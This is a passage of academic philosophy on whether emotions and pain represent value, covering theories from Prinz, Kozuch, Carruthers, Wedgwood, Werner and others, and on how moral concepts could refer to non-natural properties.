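4. Her fear *represents* danger, because dangers reliably trigger it by way of the bodily changes, and because it has the function of carrying information about danger.

According to Pineda (2012), Prinz departs from James by distinguishing registering from representing. Without this distinction, the hiker's fear would seem to be about her racing heart. Prinz takes the idea of a representational function from Dretske and Millikan, and this idea allows for misrepresentation. If a drug makes the hiker's heart race while she is safe at home, her fear registers the changes in her body correctly but represents a danger that does not exist.

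For other emotions, Prinz borrows the psychologist Richard Lazarus's list of "core relational themes". The theme of fright is an immediate and overwhelming physical danger, and the theme of anger is "a demeaning offense against me and mine". According to a review of *Gut Reactions* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Prinz takes these themes to describe the content of emotions, not their structure. So the hiker's fear can represent danger without containing a thought about danger. Prinz also thinks experience can recalibrate an emotion, which would explain how people come to fear exams.

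Danger is fairly easy to describe in natural terms, since it is roughly a high chance of injury. A demeaning offence is harder to describe this way. If it is treatment worse than a person deserves, then anger represents a property that non-naturalists will say is non-natural, and we still need to explain how anger could represent it. If it is only a loss of social standing, then a bully's anger at a victim who stands up to him in public may be accurate.

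In *The Tracking Dogma in the Philosophy of Emotion*, Morag (2017) doubts that emotions are reliable enough for Prinz's theory. Fear tracks danger reliably only if people normally feel it when they are in danger and rarely feel it otherwise. Morag argues that the scientific evidence does not establish this and that everyday experience counts against it. Even when people reliably fear bears, for example, they may be responding to bears rather than to danger.

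Here too, a state might represent either a value or its grounds. Prinz can reply that fear has the function of detecting danger because our ancestors gained nothing by avoiding harmless bears. This reply resembles Millikan's account of the frog and would allow fear to represent danger even if most fears were false alarms. But Prinz also requires dangers to cause fear reliably, so the appeal to function does not fully answer Morag.

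### Why fear should feel the way it does

*The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value* (2024) objects that Prinz's theory makes the pairing of feelings with values arbitrary. On his theory, the hiker's fear is a perception of her own body, and it represents danger only because of its triggers and function. If those had been different, the very same feeling could seemingly have represented the arrival of food. Such arbitrariness is unsurprising in words, since any sound could have meant danger. But fear seems suited to danger because of how it feels, and it is hard to believe that the same feeling could have been how some creature perceived good luck.

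Prinz could accept the consequence and explain away the appearance that fear suits danger. A native English speaker may feel that "snake" is just the right word for snakes, but she would have felt the same about another word if she had grown up with it. Perhaps fear likewise seems to suit danger only because we have always felt it in dangerous situations. This is difficult to test because nobody has lived with the other pairing.

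He could also point out that the bodily changes are useful. A racing heart and tense muscles prepare the hiker to run, so it makes sense that natural selection paired them with danger rather than rest. But a racing heart is useful in other situations too. Carruthers (2023) notes in *On Valence* that joy and rage involve high levels of bodily arousal, as terror does. The usefulness of arousal therefore explains why fear feels different from contentment, but not why it feels different from joy.

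An obvious difference is that fear is unpleasant and joy is pleasant. If we appeal to this, we need to know why unpleasant feelings should represent bad things. Gray (2019), in *On the Content and Character of Pain Experience*, asks why, even if pain represents something as bad for us, representing it should feel bad. Gray answers that pain also has the function of motivating us. A person whose arm is too close to a candle wants the pain to stop, and usually the best way to stop it is to move her arm. If the pain had felt pleasant, she would have had no such reason to move. On this view, it is not arbitrary that representing something as bad feels bad, but we cannot explain how pain feels by its representational content alone.

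Strong representationalists think that the content does explain the feeling, because how an experience feels is nothing over and above what it represents. On their view, a state that represented good luck could not have felt like fear, so the same feeling could not have been paired with a different value. The drawback is that feelings then depend on a creature's history or surroundings. Two creatures with identical brains could feel differently because their brain states represent different things. Aydede and Fulkerson (2014) attribute this consequence to the theory in *Affect*. Prinz cannot easily give the strong representationalists' answer, because he identifies the feeling with a perception of bodily changes, and those could be the same whatever the emotion represents.

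### Harm, fitness and adaptive value

The debate about what unpleasantness represents has mostly concerned pain. After a certain brain operation, people with severe chronic pain say they still feel the pain but no longer mind it. Philosophers therefore distinguish a sensory component of pain, which seems to represent a cut or a burn in some part of the body, from the component that makes it hurt. They call the second component "affect" or "valence". Valence can be positive, as in pleasure, or negative, as in pain. Some think negative valence is a command to make something stop. Others think it represents a property, but they disagree about which one.

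The strong representationalists Brian Cutter and Michael Tye proposed in 2011 that the unpleasantness of a pain represents a bodily disturbance as bad for the person to a certain degree. In their view, being bad for her is being apt to harm her. A thing harms a creature to the extent that it hinders the creature or one of its parts in performing its functions. Similarly, they think pleasure represents something as apt to benefit her.

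Cutter and Tye's argument relies on a tracking theory of content, which Gray sets out. On this theory, a state represents that p if, under optimal conditions, a person is in that state if and only if p, and *because* p. Optimal conditions are roughly those that natural selection designed the system to work in. The "because" adds a causal requirement, which they argue badness meets. They think that, necessarily, a thing is bad for us if and only if it is apt to harm us, and that our brains can be causally sensitive to that aptness.

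Kozuch (2018), in *No Pain, No Gain (in Darwinian Fitness)*, objects that aptness to harm does not vary closely enough with how good or bad things feel. He gives several examples:

- People feel bad when a group excludes them, even in a computer game of catch in which the other players never throw them the ball. The exclusion does nothing to their bodies.
- Parents feel terrible when they see their child badly injured, although their own bodies are in no danger.
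- An orgasm is intensely pleasant, but its known health benefits are modest.

Cutter and Tye might reply that these events affect people's health by raising or lowering their stress, or that harm includes psychological harm. Kozuch answers that this explains whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, but not how strong it is. Stress damages health only over long periods, so a single insult is barely apt to harm anyone, yet it can hurt a great deal. Cutter and Tye also cannot easily restrict their theory to bodily pain, since they mean it to apply to the pleasant or unpleasant character of all experiences, as Aydede and Fulkerson report.

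Kozuch proposes that affect represents effects on fitness, meaning changes in a creature's prospects of passing on its genes, including the copies its relatives carry. When an event feels bad, a creature usually becomes motivated to avoid events of that type, and the motivation is stronger the worse the event felt. Suppose two animals differ only in that one finds scratches mildly unpleasant and the other finds them agonising. The second may go without a badly needed meal because it will not crawl through a thicket to get it, so the first is likely to leave more descendants. Kozuch argues that natural selection therefore pushes affect to match the average fitness effects of each type of event, in both direction and strength. He concludes that affect would match these effects under optimal conditions, and so represents them.

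Kozuch's theory handles the examples that caused trouble for Cutter and Tye. Exclusion from a group weakens a person's alliances, and a child carries half of each parent's genes. Most sex does not lead to conception, but when it does, the effect on fitness is so large that the average effect is still large. Vaccinations are an apparent counterexample because they hurt but improve our prospects. Kozuch replies that they are too recent for natural selection to have made them pleasant. Migraines are another because they have no obvious connection with fitness, and he suggests that the brain mistakes them for something like a head injury.

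This view relies heavily on the appeal to optimal conditions. Kozuch says that natural selection rarely produces the best possible design, and that it would be surprising if affect matched fitness effects for every type of event. If so, even a healthy animal in a stable environment might not have feelings that matched those effects. He also admits that his examples do not refute Cutter and Tye, since they can say that affect would match aptness to harm under optimal conditions. He argues only that fitness is the more natural candidate, because selection would have most strongly favored affect that matched it. His theory also needs a way to decide which type an event belongs to, because sex in general has a high average effect on fitness but sex with contraception has almost none.

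Carruthers arrives at nearly the same property by studying decisions and learning. When a man considers eating a slice of chocolate cake, he imagines eating it, and the positive valence of what he imagines counts in favour of doing so. If the cake turns out to be better than he expected, his brain raises the value it has stored for cake. Natural selection has fixed the value of some things, such as drinking when thirsty, but people learn the value of others. For example, someone who wakes up vomiting after eating chicken salad may find chicken disgusting for weeks.

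According to Carruthers, valence plays this role in decisions and learning because it carries information about adaptive value, roughly how far something helps or hinders the creature's fitness. He argues that any viable informational or teleological theory of content implies that valence represents adaptive value. Unlike Kozuch, he does not try to explain how pain feels by what it represents. He thinks that valence can be unconscious, and that snails and many insects have it.

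### Aydede and Fulkerson on "good for me but so painful"

Aydede and Fulkerson think no theory of this kind can explain how pain feels. They imagine a doctor removing scar tissue from a patient's burn to prevent further complications. The patient says the procedure is good for her but very painful. If being painful were the same as being harmful, she would be contradicting herself, but she clearly isn't.

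Representationalists might say that painfulness turns out to be harmfulness, just as Londres turns out to be London. Aydede and Fulkerson reply that someone who thinks Londres is pretty and London is not will change his mind when he learns they are the same city. But no discovery seems likely to make the patient take back what she said.

Most representationalists avoid this problem by saying that "painful" describes the patient's experience, not the operation. They say her experience is painful because it mistakenly represents the operation as harmful. Aydede and Fulkerson reply that this conflicts with strong representationalism's claim that experience is transparent. According to that claim, a woman who attends to her experience of a tomato finds only the tomato's redness, not some further quality of the experience. So she can think about her experience of red only if she has the concept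 of red. By the same reasoning, she could think of an experience as painful only if she had the concept of harm. But people can know that they are in pain without having that concept, and they certainly do not need the concept of fitness. Aydede and Fulkerson think the same objection applies to any other objective property that affect might represent.

Kozuch answers that this test is too strict. His theory is about the underlying nature of what affect represents, just as the theory that water is H2O is about what water is. The underlying nature of red is probably a pattern of reflected light, but people can notice their experiences of red without having a concept of that pattern. Likewise, they do not need the concept of fitness to notice that they are in pain.

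This is a good answer to the demand for a concept of fitness, but pain still differs from colour. A woman who notices her experience of red also has an ordinary concept, RED, which she applies to tomatoes. Kozuch needs an ordinary concept that the woman could apply to what pain represents, and PAINFUL is not such a concept if it describes only her experience. The best candidate is probably BAD FOR ME. The patient can then say that the operation feels bad for her but is good for her, just as a stick in water looks bent but is straight. But this works only if representing something as reducing fitness is a way of representing it as bad.

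The objection is less of a problem for Carruthers. He says he is not analysing our ordinary concepts, and his argument does not require pain to be transparent.

### Whether reducing fitness is a way of being bad

Carruthers says that valence does not represent goodness or badness "as such", because it is more primitive than any concept of them. He compares it with the sense of number that people share with many animals, which lets a creature notice that one group is larger than another even if it has no concept of number. We can interpret this comparison in two ways. Perhaps badness is just adaptive disvalue, and a creature can represent it without a concept of badness, just as it can represent number without a concept of number. Or perhaps the creature represents only adaptive disvalue, and representing badness requires a concept of it.

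Some examples suggest that the two properties are different. A man who has a vasectomy drastically reduces his chances of passing on his genes, but if he does not want children, few people would say this was bad for him. Conversely, warriors who kill their neighbours and take their land may improve their own fitness. On Kozuch's theory, a warrior's delight in such a raid and a survivor's grief could both be accurate, since each feeling concerns the prospects of the person who has it. But the warrior and the survivor disagree if one thinks the raid was good and the other thinks it was terrible.

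The case of the person who sees the hoodlums burning the cat raises a similar difficulty. Kozuch mentions that witnessing cruelty can cause positive or negative affect. On his theory, the onlooker's distress is accurate only if events of this type tend to reduce her fitness, perhaps because people who torture animals are dangerous neighbours. The cat's suffering would then matter to the accuracy of her distress only as a sign of danger to her or her relatives. On Cutter and Tye's theory, her distress seems mistaken, since the fire is not apt to harm her.

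A defender of Moore could grant that feelings represent harm or adaptive value but deny that we are thinking about either when we think something is bad. She could use the open question argument again, since someone who knows that an event will reduce her fitness can still ask whether it is bad. She could also appeal to Moore's principle that exactly similar things have the same intrinsic value. Two exactly similar cuts can have very different effects on fitness if only one of the two people has antibiotics, so a cut's effect on fitness cannot be its intrinsic value.

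She may add that these theories overlook the badness of pain itself. Nothing harmful happens to the patient whose doctor removes her scar tissue, but her pain still seems bad. If only the damage that pain represents were bad, taking a painkiller would be like shooting the messenger, which is what philosophers call this objection. Gray agrees that pain is bad for the person who feels it, and not merely because of what it leads to. But on Cutter and Tye's theory, pain represents the badness of a bodily disturbance, not its own badness.

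She would also reject Cutter and Tye's argument that our brains are sensitive to badness. Even if badness necessarily accompanies aptness to harm, it may not cause anything that happens in our brains, just as the falling branch's shadow did not cause the walker's injury.

The naturalist replies that there was nothing further to represent. If valence represents adaptive value, we can explain how it guides decisions and learning without mentioning an irreducible badness. Sinclair's point about wrongness applies here too, since tracking irreducible badness would have given our ancestors no further advantage. Whether reducing fitness is bad may seem an open question only because we have two concepts of one property, as with water and H2O.

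This reply is convincing for the feelings of snails, and perhaps for most of ours, but it is less convincing for judgements. Carruthers himself describes an experienced doctor who sees that a serious injury is bad, although she no longer finds such sights unpleasant. Her judgement involves the concept of badness but no negative valence. Perhaps she acquired the concept from earlier unpleasant experiences, and it refers to whatever they represented. But people also make judgements that go against their feelings. Suppose a woman enjoys taking revenge on a rival but thinks that it is bad. If BAD refers to adaptive disvalue, then whenever revenge improves her prospects, her pleasure is accurate and her judgement is false. A naturalist who finds that hard to accept needs an account of what the concept refers to that is separate from the theory of valence.

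## The view that reference to value needs no causal link

On a causal theory, the woman who enjoys her revenge but judges it bad must be thinking about something that can affect her, so she cannot be thinking about causally inert badness. Some philosophers reply that her concept BAD could instead get its reference from how it guides her decisions, from the tradition in which she learned it, from the special nature of badness, or from how she justifies her beliefs about badness.

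Such a theory still has to connect GOOD with goodness rather than with one of the competing properties Suikkanen describes. The most troublesome is a natural property that necessarily accompanies goodness. We can construct one by taking every possible good thing, describing each completely in natural terms, and joining the descriptions with "or". Every good thing fits one of these descriptions, and because value supervenes on ordinary facts, anything that fits one of them is good. GOOD might also refer to a different non-natural property, such as wrongness, or to an artificial one, such as being either good in our region of the universe or cruel elsewhere.

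### Wedgwood on judgement and intention

Ralph Wedgwood argues in *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms* (2001) that a moral term's role in practical reasoning determines which property it stands for. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, theories of this kind explain an expression's meaning by what people do with it, not by what it is made of or what accompanies it.

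Wedgwood's model is the word "or", which nobody understands by being in causal contact with anything. Anyone who understands it follows two rules. If she accepts that it is raining, she is committed to accepting that it is raining or snowing, and the same is true if she accepts that it is snowing. As Suikkanen explains, Wedgwood uses two tests to get from these rules to what "or" stands for:

- **Validity:** the rules must never lead from a truth to a falsehood. This means that "or" cannot stand for what "and" stands for, since it may be raining without snowing.
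- **Completeness:** the conclusion must be true only when one of the rules would lead to it from a truth. This means that "It is raining or snowing" cannot be true when it is only hailing.

For OUGHT, the rule leads from a judgement to an intention. Wedgwood thinks it is a conceptual truth that a rational person who judges that she ought to do something also intends to do it. Intentions and preferences cannot be true, so he replaces truth with correctness. A preference is correct if it conforms to the goals of practical reasoning, whatever they are. Someone who judges that a walk is better than a nap is committed to preferring the walk. The two tests then imply that "better than" refers to a relation that holds exactly when it is correct to prefer one thing to the other.

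Enoch adopted a version of this theory to answer his own question about how "good" comes to refer to goodness. The theory is attractive partly because it allows people with very different moral views to share a concept, as long as it guides their decisions in the same way. The two communities on Moral Twin Earth would then be disagreeing after all.

Werner objects that a concept's link with intention is not enough to determine what it refers to. He imagines Anya, who has a concept he calls O*. If she is rational, she intends to do whatever she judges that she O* to do. But she decides what she O* to do by working out which action would cause rabbits the most pain, and she may even regard this connection as a conceptual truth. O* has the same link with intention as OUGHT, yet Werner thinks it clearly does not refer to what we ought to do, unless we are gravely mistaken about our obligations.

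A defender of Wedgwood could reply that O* is the concept OUGHT and that Anya has appalling beliefs about what she ought to do. That seems right about many people with cruel moralities, since we want to say that we disagree with them. Anya's case is therefore not decisive, but Werner's general point does not depend on her cruelty. Wedgwood's rule describes what should follow from a judgement, not what should lead to it, so a person could obey the rule without being sensitive to any feature of the world. Werner thinks the theory also needs an "input condition" describing when people are disposed to apply the concept. But everyone who has the concept would have to share these dispositions, at least roughly. A condition strict enough to exclude Anya might also exclude people whose moralities are merely unusual, and we could then no longer disagree with them.

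In *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?*, Schroeter and Schroeter (2003) had already argued that Wedgwood "cannot get so much for so little". On one interpretation of his theory, a moral term's conceptual role does not justify assigning it a normative property. On the other, a person can have the concept only if she already understands normative notions. Wedgwood's theory may use the notion of correctness to explain what a concept refers to, as long as a person can have the concept without that notion.

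### Four people with one practical role

Schroeter and Schroeter later extended their criticism to any theory on which a term's practical role is enough to determine its reference. The main target of their *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?* (2021) is a principle that Matti Eklund calls "Referential Normativity", according to which two terms with the same normative role must refer to the same thing. They imagine four people who use a term "N" to guide their choices and feelings. Anne applies it only to selfless charity, Beth to wanton cruelty, Chris to satisfying his current whims, and Doug to eating pizza. Each lives in an isolated community that roughly agrees with him or her.

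Suppose that "N" refers to maximising happiness for all four speakers. This interpretation might help us predict and explain what Anne does, but it is useless for the other three. It also holds Doug to a standard that has no basis in his use of the term. Doug could equally insist that all four are talking about maximising pizza consumption, which Anne would find just as arbitrary. Schroeter and Schroeter conclude that the term's practical role does not select any property. If a term had only that role, they think it would more plausibly express the speaker's commitments than refer to something.

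Robbie Williams's reply does not rely on Anne's or Doug's opinions. He thinks a correct interpretation makes people's use of a term reasonable by the real standards of practical reason. Suppose people blame whoever does an act they judge "wrong" and blame no one for acts they judge not wrong. If blame is in fact appropriate only for violations of Kant's categorical imperative, then "wrong" refers to such violations, even when a pizza lover uses the word.

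Schroeter and Schroeter answer that this works only if how people decide which acts are wrong makes no difference to what "wrong" refers to. If Doug's methods of classifying acts count as well as his habits of blame, the methods favour a different property, and Williams accepts that the reference is then indeterminate. Schroeter and Schroeter think that ignoring the methods requires strong assumptions about what it takes to understand a word. This is a reasonable worry, although ignoring the methods is also what allows Doug to be mistaken.

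Williams's theory makes the reference of "wrong" depend on which acts deserve blame, which is itself a moral question. This may not be a defect. In *Normative Commitments in Metanormative Theory*, Väyrynen (2018) argues that some theories of how normative terms refer carry commitments about what matters morally, and that this need not make them less credible.

Another paper, *What Makes Normative Concepts Normative*, questions Eklund's view that concepts such as OUGHT are normative because of their role. It defends the alternative that they are normative because they refer to normative properties. If that is right, we cannot use the fact that OUGHT is a normative concept to explain how it refers.

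Suikkanen's objection to Wedgwood applies even if the practical role settles exactly which things are good or better than others. A natural property made by joining descriptions with "or" would still accompany the non-natural one in every possible case, so it would pass the tests of validity and completeness equally well. Wedgwood seems to accept something like this, since he concedes that his theory is compatible with naturalism if the goals of practical reasoning can be described in purely natural terms. So a non-naturalist who adopts the theory needs a further reason to think that "better than" refers to anything non-natural.

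### Schroeter and Schroeter on traditions of use

The theories discussed so far try to determine what one person's concept refers to. On the "connectedness model" that Schroeter and Schroeter defend, we should instead interpret a whole tradition of use at once. Memory connects a woman's current thoughts about wrongness with those she had as a child, and conversation connects them with other people's. She takes them all to be about the same topic. Schroeter and Schroeter explain in *Metasemantics and Metaethics* that such a view by default assigns the same content to all the connected uses, however much people's beliefs differ.

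These connections between thoughts are partly causal, but wrongness itself does not have to cause any of the thoughts. The model therefore does not rule out reference to causally inert properties.

Their article on Eklund describes how a tradition can be about something that its members misunderstand. John Dalton believed that atoms were indivisible, but he was plausibly referring to what we call atoms, because his experiments and explanatory aims concerned the structures that chemists now describe. Later physicists could therefore correct him without changing the subject. Democritus also had a theory of indivisible particles, but nothing in his practice makes it plausible that he meant atoms rather than molecules or subatomic particles. Similarly, people in a moral tradition might be wrong about slavery for centuries and still be thinking about the property that later members understand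 better.

One consequence is that perfect duplicates of us on a distant planet would not mean what we mean by "right", because their use of the word has no historical connection with ours. Their word and ours might still refer to the same property, as "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both refer to Venus.

To find out what a tradition refers to, we ask what its members would conclude after idealised reflection, in which they have all the relevant information and apply their own methods for working out what they have been talking about. They must also respect the tradition's history, and cannot dismiss earlier members as hopelessly confused. *Concepts as shared regulative ideals* presents this model as vindicating the perspective of people who use a concept, since they already treat their disagreements as being about one topic.

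Werner argues that non-naturalists face a dilemma about what information goes into the idealisation. In the case of WATER, we can describe the clear liquid in lakes and rivers without calling it water, and people with this information would agree that their concept refers to H2O. There are two ways to do something similar for WRONG, and he thinks neither works:

- If the information includes only natural facts, it may not settle what is wrong. Most non-naturalists think that someone could be perfectly rational and know every natural fact, yet be ignorant or mistaken about value.
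- If the information also includes normative facts, we have to state them with concepts such as REASON. But we wanted to explain how concepts like these refer, so the explanation is circular.

Schroeter and Schroeter could avoid the first problem by letting people start from convictions their tradition already accepts, such as that suffering is bad. The account would require only that people hold these convictions, without assuming that they are true. Combined with enough natural information, they might lead everyone to the same verdicts. But the verdicts would then determine what WRONG applies to, so idealised reflection could never be mistaken about it. Non-naturalists who think wrongness does not depend on our responses will find that hard to accept.

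Werner admits he has not shown that the second problem is insoluble. He also mentions that some philosophers think a person cannot fully grasp a normative concept and still be badly wrong about how it applies. These philosophers could reject the first half of the dilemma, though they would need to explain what makes a grasp of WRONG a grasp of a non-natural property.

### Reference magnetism

The theories discussed so far look for an answer in what people think and do. David Lewis suggested that the answer may partly lie in the things they refer to. Suppose we call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date in the distant future, or blue and nobody examines it before then. Everything green that anyone has examined so far is also grue, so our past use of "green" fits both properties, yet nobody thinks that "green" means grue.

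Lewis's explanation is that only some properties mark real divisions in nature. Philosophers call these properties "elite". Being gold is fairly elite, because all gold has atomic number 79. Being fashionable is not, because a trench coat and a dinner party can both be fashionable without having much in common. According to the doctrine of reference magnetism, elite properties are easier to refer to. If our use of a word fits several properties equally well, the word refers to the most elite of them.

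This is not a complete theory of reference, since it only chooses among properties that some other theory has already selected. Suikkanen combines it with the view that moral words refer to whatever would make our carefully considered moral convictions true. He thinks this second view fails on its own, for two reasons. First, the same convictions would be true if "good" referred to the long natural property that accompanies goodness. Second, Hilary Putnam showed that we can reinterpret all our words together. "Eating meat" could refer to trench coats and "wrong" to being fashionable, so that "Eating meat is wrong" would be true if trench coats were fashionable. With suitable changes to our other words, all our convictions would remain true.

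Reference magnetism excludes both interpretations if goodness is as simple as Moore thought. Having a simple property is a basic way for things to be alike, so Suikkanen counts goodness as perfectly elite. The competing natural property is a list of descriptions. Mary's helping her elderly aunt with the shopping fits one description and a just distribution of the world's resources fits another, but the two are not much alike in natural respects. Being fashionable is not elite either. Mass and charge may be as elite as goodness, but reinterpreting all our moral words this way would require a different physical property for each word, and Suikkanen thinks it unlikely that there are exactly the right number.

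This argument can fairly assume that non-natural goodness exists, because the question was how we could refer to it if it did. It is more open to the objection that all good things might also share a natural property. If hedonists are right, this could be the property of maximising pleasure, which is not just a list. Suikkanen thinks this property is probably less elite than a simple non-natural one, but he admits that non-naturalists have to explain how to compare the two. Schroeter and Schroeter doubt that there is a principled way to rank moral and causal properties on a single scale.

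They also think the doctrine could prove too much. If goodness, or rightness, attracts reference so strongly that a utilitarian and a Kantian both refer to it despite their different criteria, it might also attract their technical terms "maximises utility" and "satisfies the categorical imperative". Those terms are supposed to refer to different properties.

### Werner's two worries about magnetism

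Magnetism cannot explain why "good" refers to goodness rather than wrongness, since both are presumably perfectly elite. Suikkanen therefore adds a network of platitudes that connect moral concepts. His examples, taken from Frank Jackson, include "the best option is the right option" and "rights impose duties". If each concept has a unique place in this network, only one assignment of properties will make all the platitudes true.

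Werner's first worry is that the places may not be unique. Suppose every normative concept can be defined in terms of GOOD and BAD. The platitudes that connect these two concepts, such as that nothing is both good and bad in the same respect, would remain true if GOOD referred to badness and BAD to goodness. Lewis discussed a similar problem about positive and negative charge. Even if the laws treat them alike, we can distinguish them because negative charge is found in the outer parts of atoms. Werner thinks non-naturalists would need a separate argument that value has some comparable asymmetry.

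Pain might seem to break the symmetry between goodness and badness. If PAIN already refers to pain, perhaps because pain has effects, then "Pain is bad" is false when BAD refers to goodness. Fixing the reference of natural concepts in this way would also limit Putnam's reinterpretations. But this solution has a problem. If a community called pain "good" and pleasure "bad", its word "good" might refer to badness and its word "bad" to goodness, and everything it said about pain might be true. We would want to say that its members were mistaken. Werner considers and rejects a related suggestion, that concepts which combine description with evaluation could break the symmetry.

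His second worry is that our concepts may not match the properties. Suppose we define WRONG partly in terms of what people deserve, and it turns out that nobody deserves anything. WRONG then depends on a defective concept, and so does any concept we define in terms of WRONG. It is unclear whether any of them still refers. The relations between concepts may also differ from those between properties. For instance, we might think two properties exclude each other when no two properties with the right connections exclude each other.

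Werner is unsure how serious this problem is. People can refer to something despite many false beliefs about it, so a sensible theory would allow some mismatch. But magnetism does not settle how much, because it only determines which property is the referent among those that already fit well enough.

### Dickie's principle

Werner's own theory starts with justification. He adapts it from Imogen Dickie's *Fixing Reference* (2015), which is mainly about how we think of ordinary objects. Dickie relies on two principles:

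1. A thought that attributes a property to an object is true if and only if the object has that property.
2. If a belief is justified, then in general the believer would be unlucky if it were false and is not merely lucky if it is true.

Suppose Werner has a justified belief that his cat Zooey is asleep. The first principle implies that the belief is true only if Zooey is asleep. The second implies that Werner would be unlucky if Zooey were awake. So if his beliefs are about Zooey, his way of justifying them must generally ensure that they match the facts about Zooey.

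Dickie argues that the reverse is also true. If a person's way of justifying a group of beliefs keeps those beliefs in line with an object, and this is not just luck, then the beliefs are about that object. Otherwise they would be about something else or about nothing. If Werner's eyesight keeps a group of his beliefs in line with Zooey, it is hard to see how they could be about a different cat, which may be awake when Zooey is asleep, and it would be equally strange if they were about nothing.

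Werner applies this to properties. He holds that a concept refers to a property if and only if the characteristic way of justifying beliefs that use the concept converges on that property, so that the believer would be unlucky if those beliefs did not track it and is not merely lucky if they do. This condition does not require the property to have effects.

People can justify the same belief in several ways, so the theory has to identify the characteristic one. Suppose a woman sees tofu in the fridge, but her roommate shouts that they have run out. She will normally trust her eyes. Dickie holds that the characteristic way is the one a person trusts in such conflicts. Werner doubts that people always trust the same one, and he prefers to ask where the justification ultimately comes from. A student may trust a mathematician's word over her own reasoning, but testimony about mathematics ultimately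 depends on someone having reasoned it out.

### Rational insight and the charge of circularity

Werner illustrates his theory with a deliberately simple account of moral knowledge, on which people learn basic moral truths by rational insight. He does not say what rational insight is. Suppose that a woman reflects on cruelty and sees that it is wrong. The reference of her concept then gets settled as follows:

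1. Rational insight is the fundamental source of justification for her beliefs about wrongness. Eyesight and testimony may help her to apply those beliefs, but they do not determine what WRONG refers to.
2. In good conditions, rational insight converges on the facts about a normative property, so her beliefs are not true merely by luck.
3. The property in question is wrongness and not goodness, because her beliefs would not be reliably true if WRONG referred to goodness.

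The second step seems to assume what the theory is meant to explain. Dickie herself denies that justification comes before reference. She thinks we understand what justifies a belief partly by knowing what tends to make such beliefs true, which requires already knowing what they are about.

Werner replies that this objection would also defeat causal theories, because a causal theorist too has to solve the disjunction problem without assuming that DOG refers to dogs. Werner suggests that we can describe good conditions for eyesight, such as adequate light and being awake and sober, without mentioning what the person sees. We also have to exclude cases in which a belief arises in a deviant way. A similar list of conditions might be possible for rational insight.

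The comparison shows that a non-circular account is not obviously impossible, but Cohen's microscope example suggests that even for eyesight a general list of conditions may not be enough. Such a list is even harder to write for rational insight, because we do not know how rational insight works. Being calm and attentive might be on the list, but Anya could be both.

We can make the theory less circular by taking each property that WRONG might refer to and asking whether the woman's beliefs would be reliably true, and not just by luck, if WRONG referred to it. This test resembles Boyd's for "good", and we can apply it without already knowing what WRONG refers to. But the long natural property that accompanies wrongness passes the test whenever wrongness does, since exactly the same acts have both.

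Werner says that the two properties differ in their own features even if they apply to the same acts. This helps only if the woman's justification is somehow sensitive to the difference. Perhaps she also believes through rational insight that wrongness is not a natural property, but a naturalist could say she is mistaken. Elsewhere in the chapter, Werner allows that WRONG would refer to a natural property if rational insight converged on one that was at least as fundamental. He thinks this is unlikely because non-naturalists usually take normative properties to be fundamental or nearly so. That answer is close to reference magnetism, since it relies on the property's special status and not on how the woman justifies her beliefs.

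### Waiting for an account of moral knowledge

Even if the theory is not circular, it shows at most that people think about non-natural value if they have a source of justification that is reliable about it, not that anyone has ever done so. Werner acknowledges that it is ironic to rely on moral knowledge here, since explaining such knowledge is one of the non-naturalist's greatest difficulties. He answers that nearly all non-naturalists already believe we have moral knowledge, so they must think an explanation exists. If they find it, they will have solved the problem of reference too.

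The explanation also cannot assume that our moral concepts already refer to non-natural properties, because it is supposed to help explain why they do. Some non-naturalists hope to explain moral knowledge by our competence with moral concepts. Werner (2020), in *Why conceptual competence won’t help the non-naturalist epistemologist*, rejects this strategy, and his theory of reference gives non-naturalists another reason to avoid it. If competence with the concept WRONG includes thinking about wrongness, it would be circular to explain moral knowledge by that competence and then use the knowledge to explain how the concept refers to wrongness.

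Werner prefers another possibility, moral perception. His theory could then use the sensibility that makes an onlooker respond to a burning cat. But Faraci's objection about Diane, whose culture shaped her perceptual system, would become more damaging. On Werner's theory, if everyone's moral beliefs depended on the luck of having the right culture, nobody would be thinking about non-natural wrongness.

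Enoch's evolutionary account has the same difficulty. If Lenman is right that it relies on a happy coincidence between survival and goodness, our beliefs are true of goodness merely by luck, but it is not mere luck that they fit what promotes survival, since natural selection explains that. On Werner's theory, GOOD would then be more likely to refer to promoting survival than to non-natural goodness.

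## The view that evaluative states direct or respond and do not describe

Boyd, Kozuch and Werner disagree about which property evaluative states represent, but all three assume that they represent one. Some philosophers reject this assumption, at least for feelings and emotions. They think that the unpleasantness of a burn is more like the order "Stop!" than the statement "This is bad", or that being afraid of a dog is a way of responding to it rather than describing it. An order is neither true nor false, so we do not have to explain what connects it with badness. If all evaluative states were like this, value could be causally inert and a causal theory of content could still be true.

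### Commands and descriptions

The sentence "The door is closed" has indicative content, so it can be true or false. "Close the door!" has imperative content, which someone can obey or disobey. According to imperativism, a mental state is pleasant or unpleasant because it has imperative content. A backache might have the content "Less of this damage!" or, on the reflexive version of the view, "Less of this ache!". Evaluativists such as Carruthers think instead that unpleasantness represents something as bad, which is a kind of description.

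In *The informational profile of valence*, Martínez and Barlassina (2026) argue that we can settle this dispute by looking at what information these states carry. They start from the sender-receiver model, which they describe as the consensus about where mental content arises. A sender turns information about the world into a signal, and a receiver uses the signal to produce behaviour. In Millikan's example, a beaver that slaps the water is the sender, and the beavers that dive are the receivers. The splash carries information about danger and about what the nearby beavers will do next. Inside a single animal, the sender and receiver could be the systems for perception and action.

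Martínez and Barlassina use two principles to tell descriptions from commands:

- Under the Informational Asymmetry Principle, a state has only indicative content if it reduces uncertainty about the world more than it reduces uncertainty about behaviour. It has only imperative content if the reverse is true.
- Under the Processing Stage Principle, a state has indicative content if it occurs closer to the intake of sensory information than to the production of behaviour. It has imperative content if it occurs closer to behaviour.

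When a woman sees a tree, her perceptual state carries information about her surroundings but little about what she will do. The reverse is true of the motor programme that moves her hand. Some states have both descriptive and directive content, and Millikan calls these "pushmi-pullyu" representations. Martínez and Barlassina treat both principles as fallible evidence of a state's content, not as definitions.

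Neither principle mentions value. They think this does not matter, because evaluativists count evaluations as descriptions, so a state that describes nothing cannot evaluate anything. An evaluativist could answer with a separate theory of what gives a state evaluative content, but as far as they know, nobody has proposed an explicit one. That claim is too strong if it covers judgements, since Wedgwood and Werner both offer theories of how evaluative concepts refer. It is closer to the truth about feelings, because Carruthers, Kozuch, and Cutter and Tye all argue that a general theory of content gives valence evaluative content, and none of them has a special theory for evaluative states.

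### What pleasure and pain are informative about

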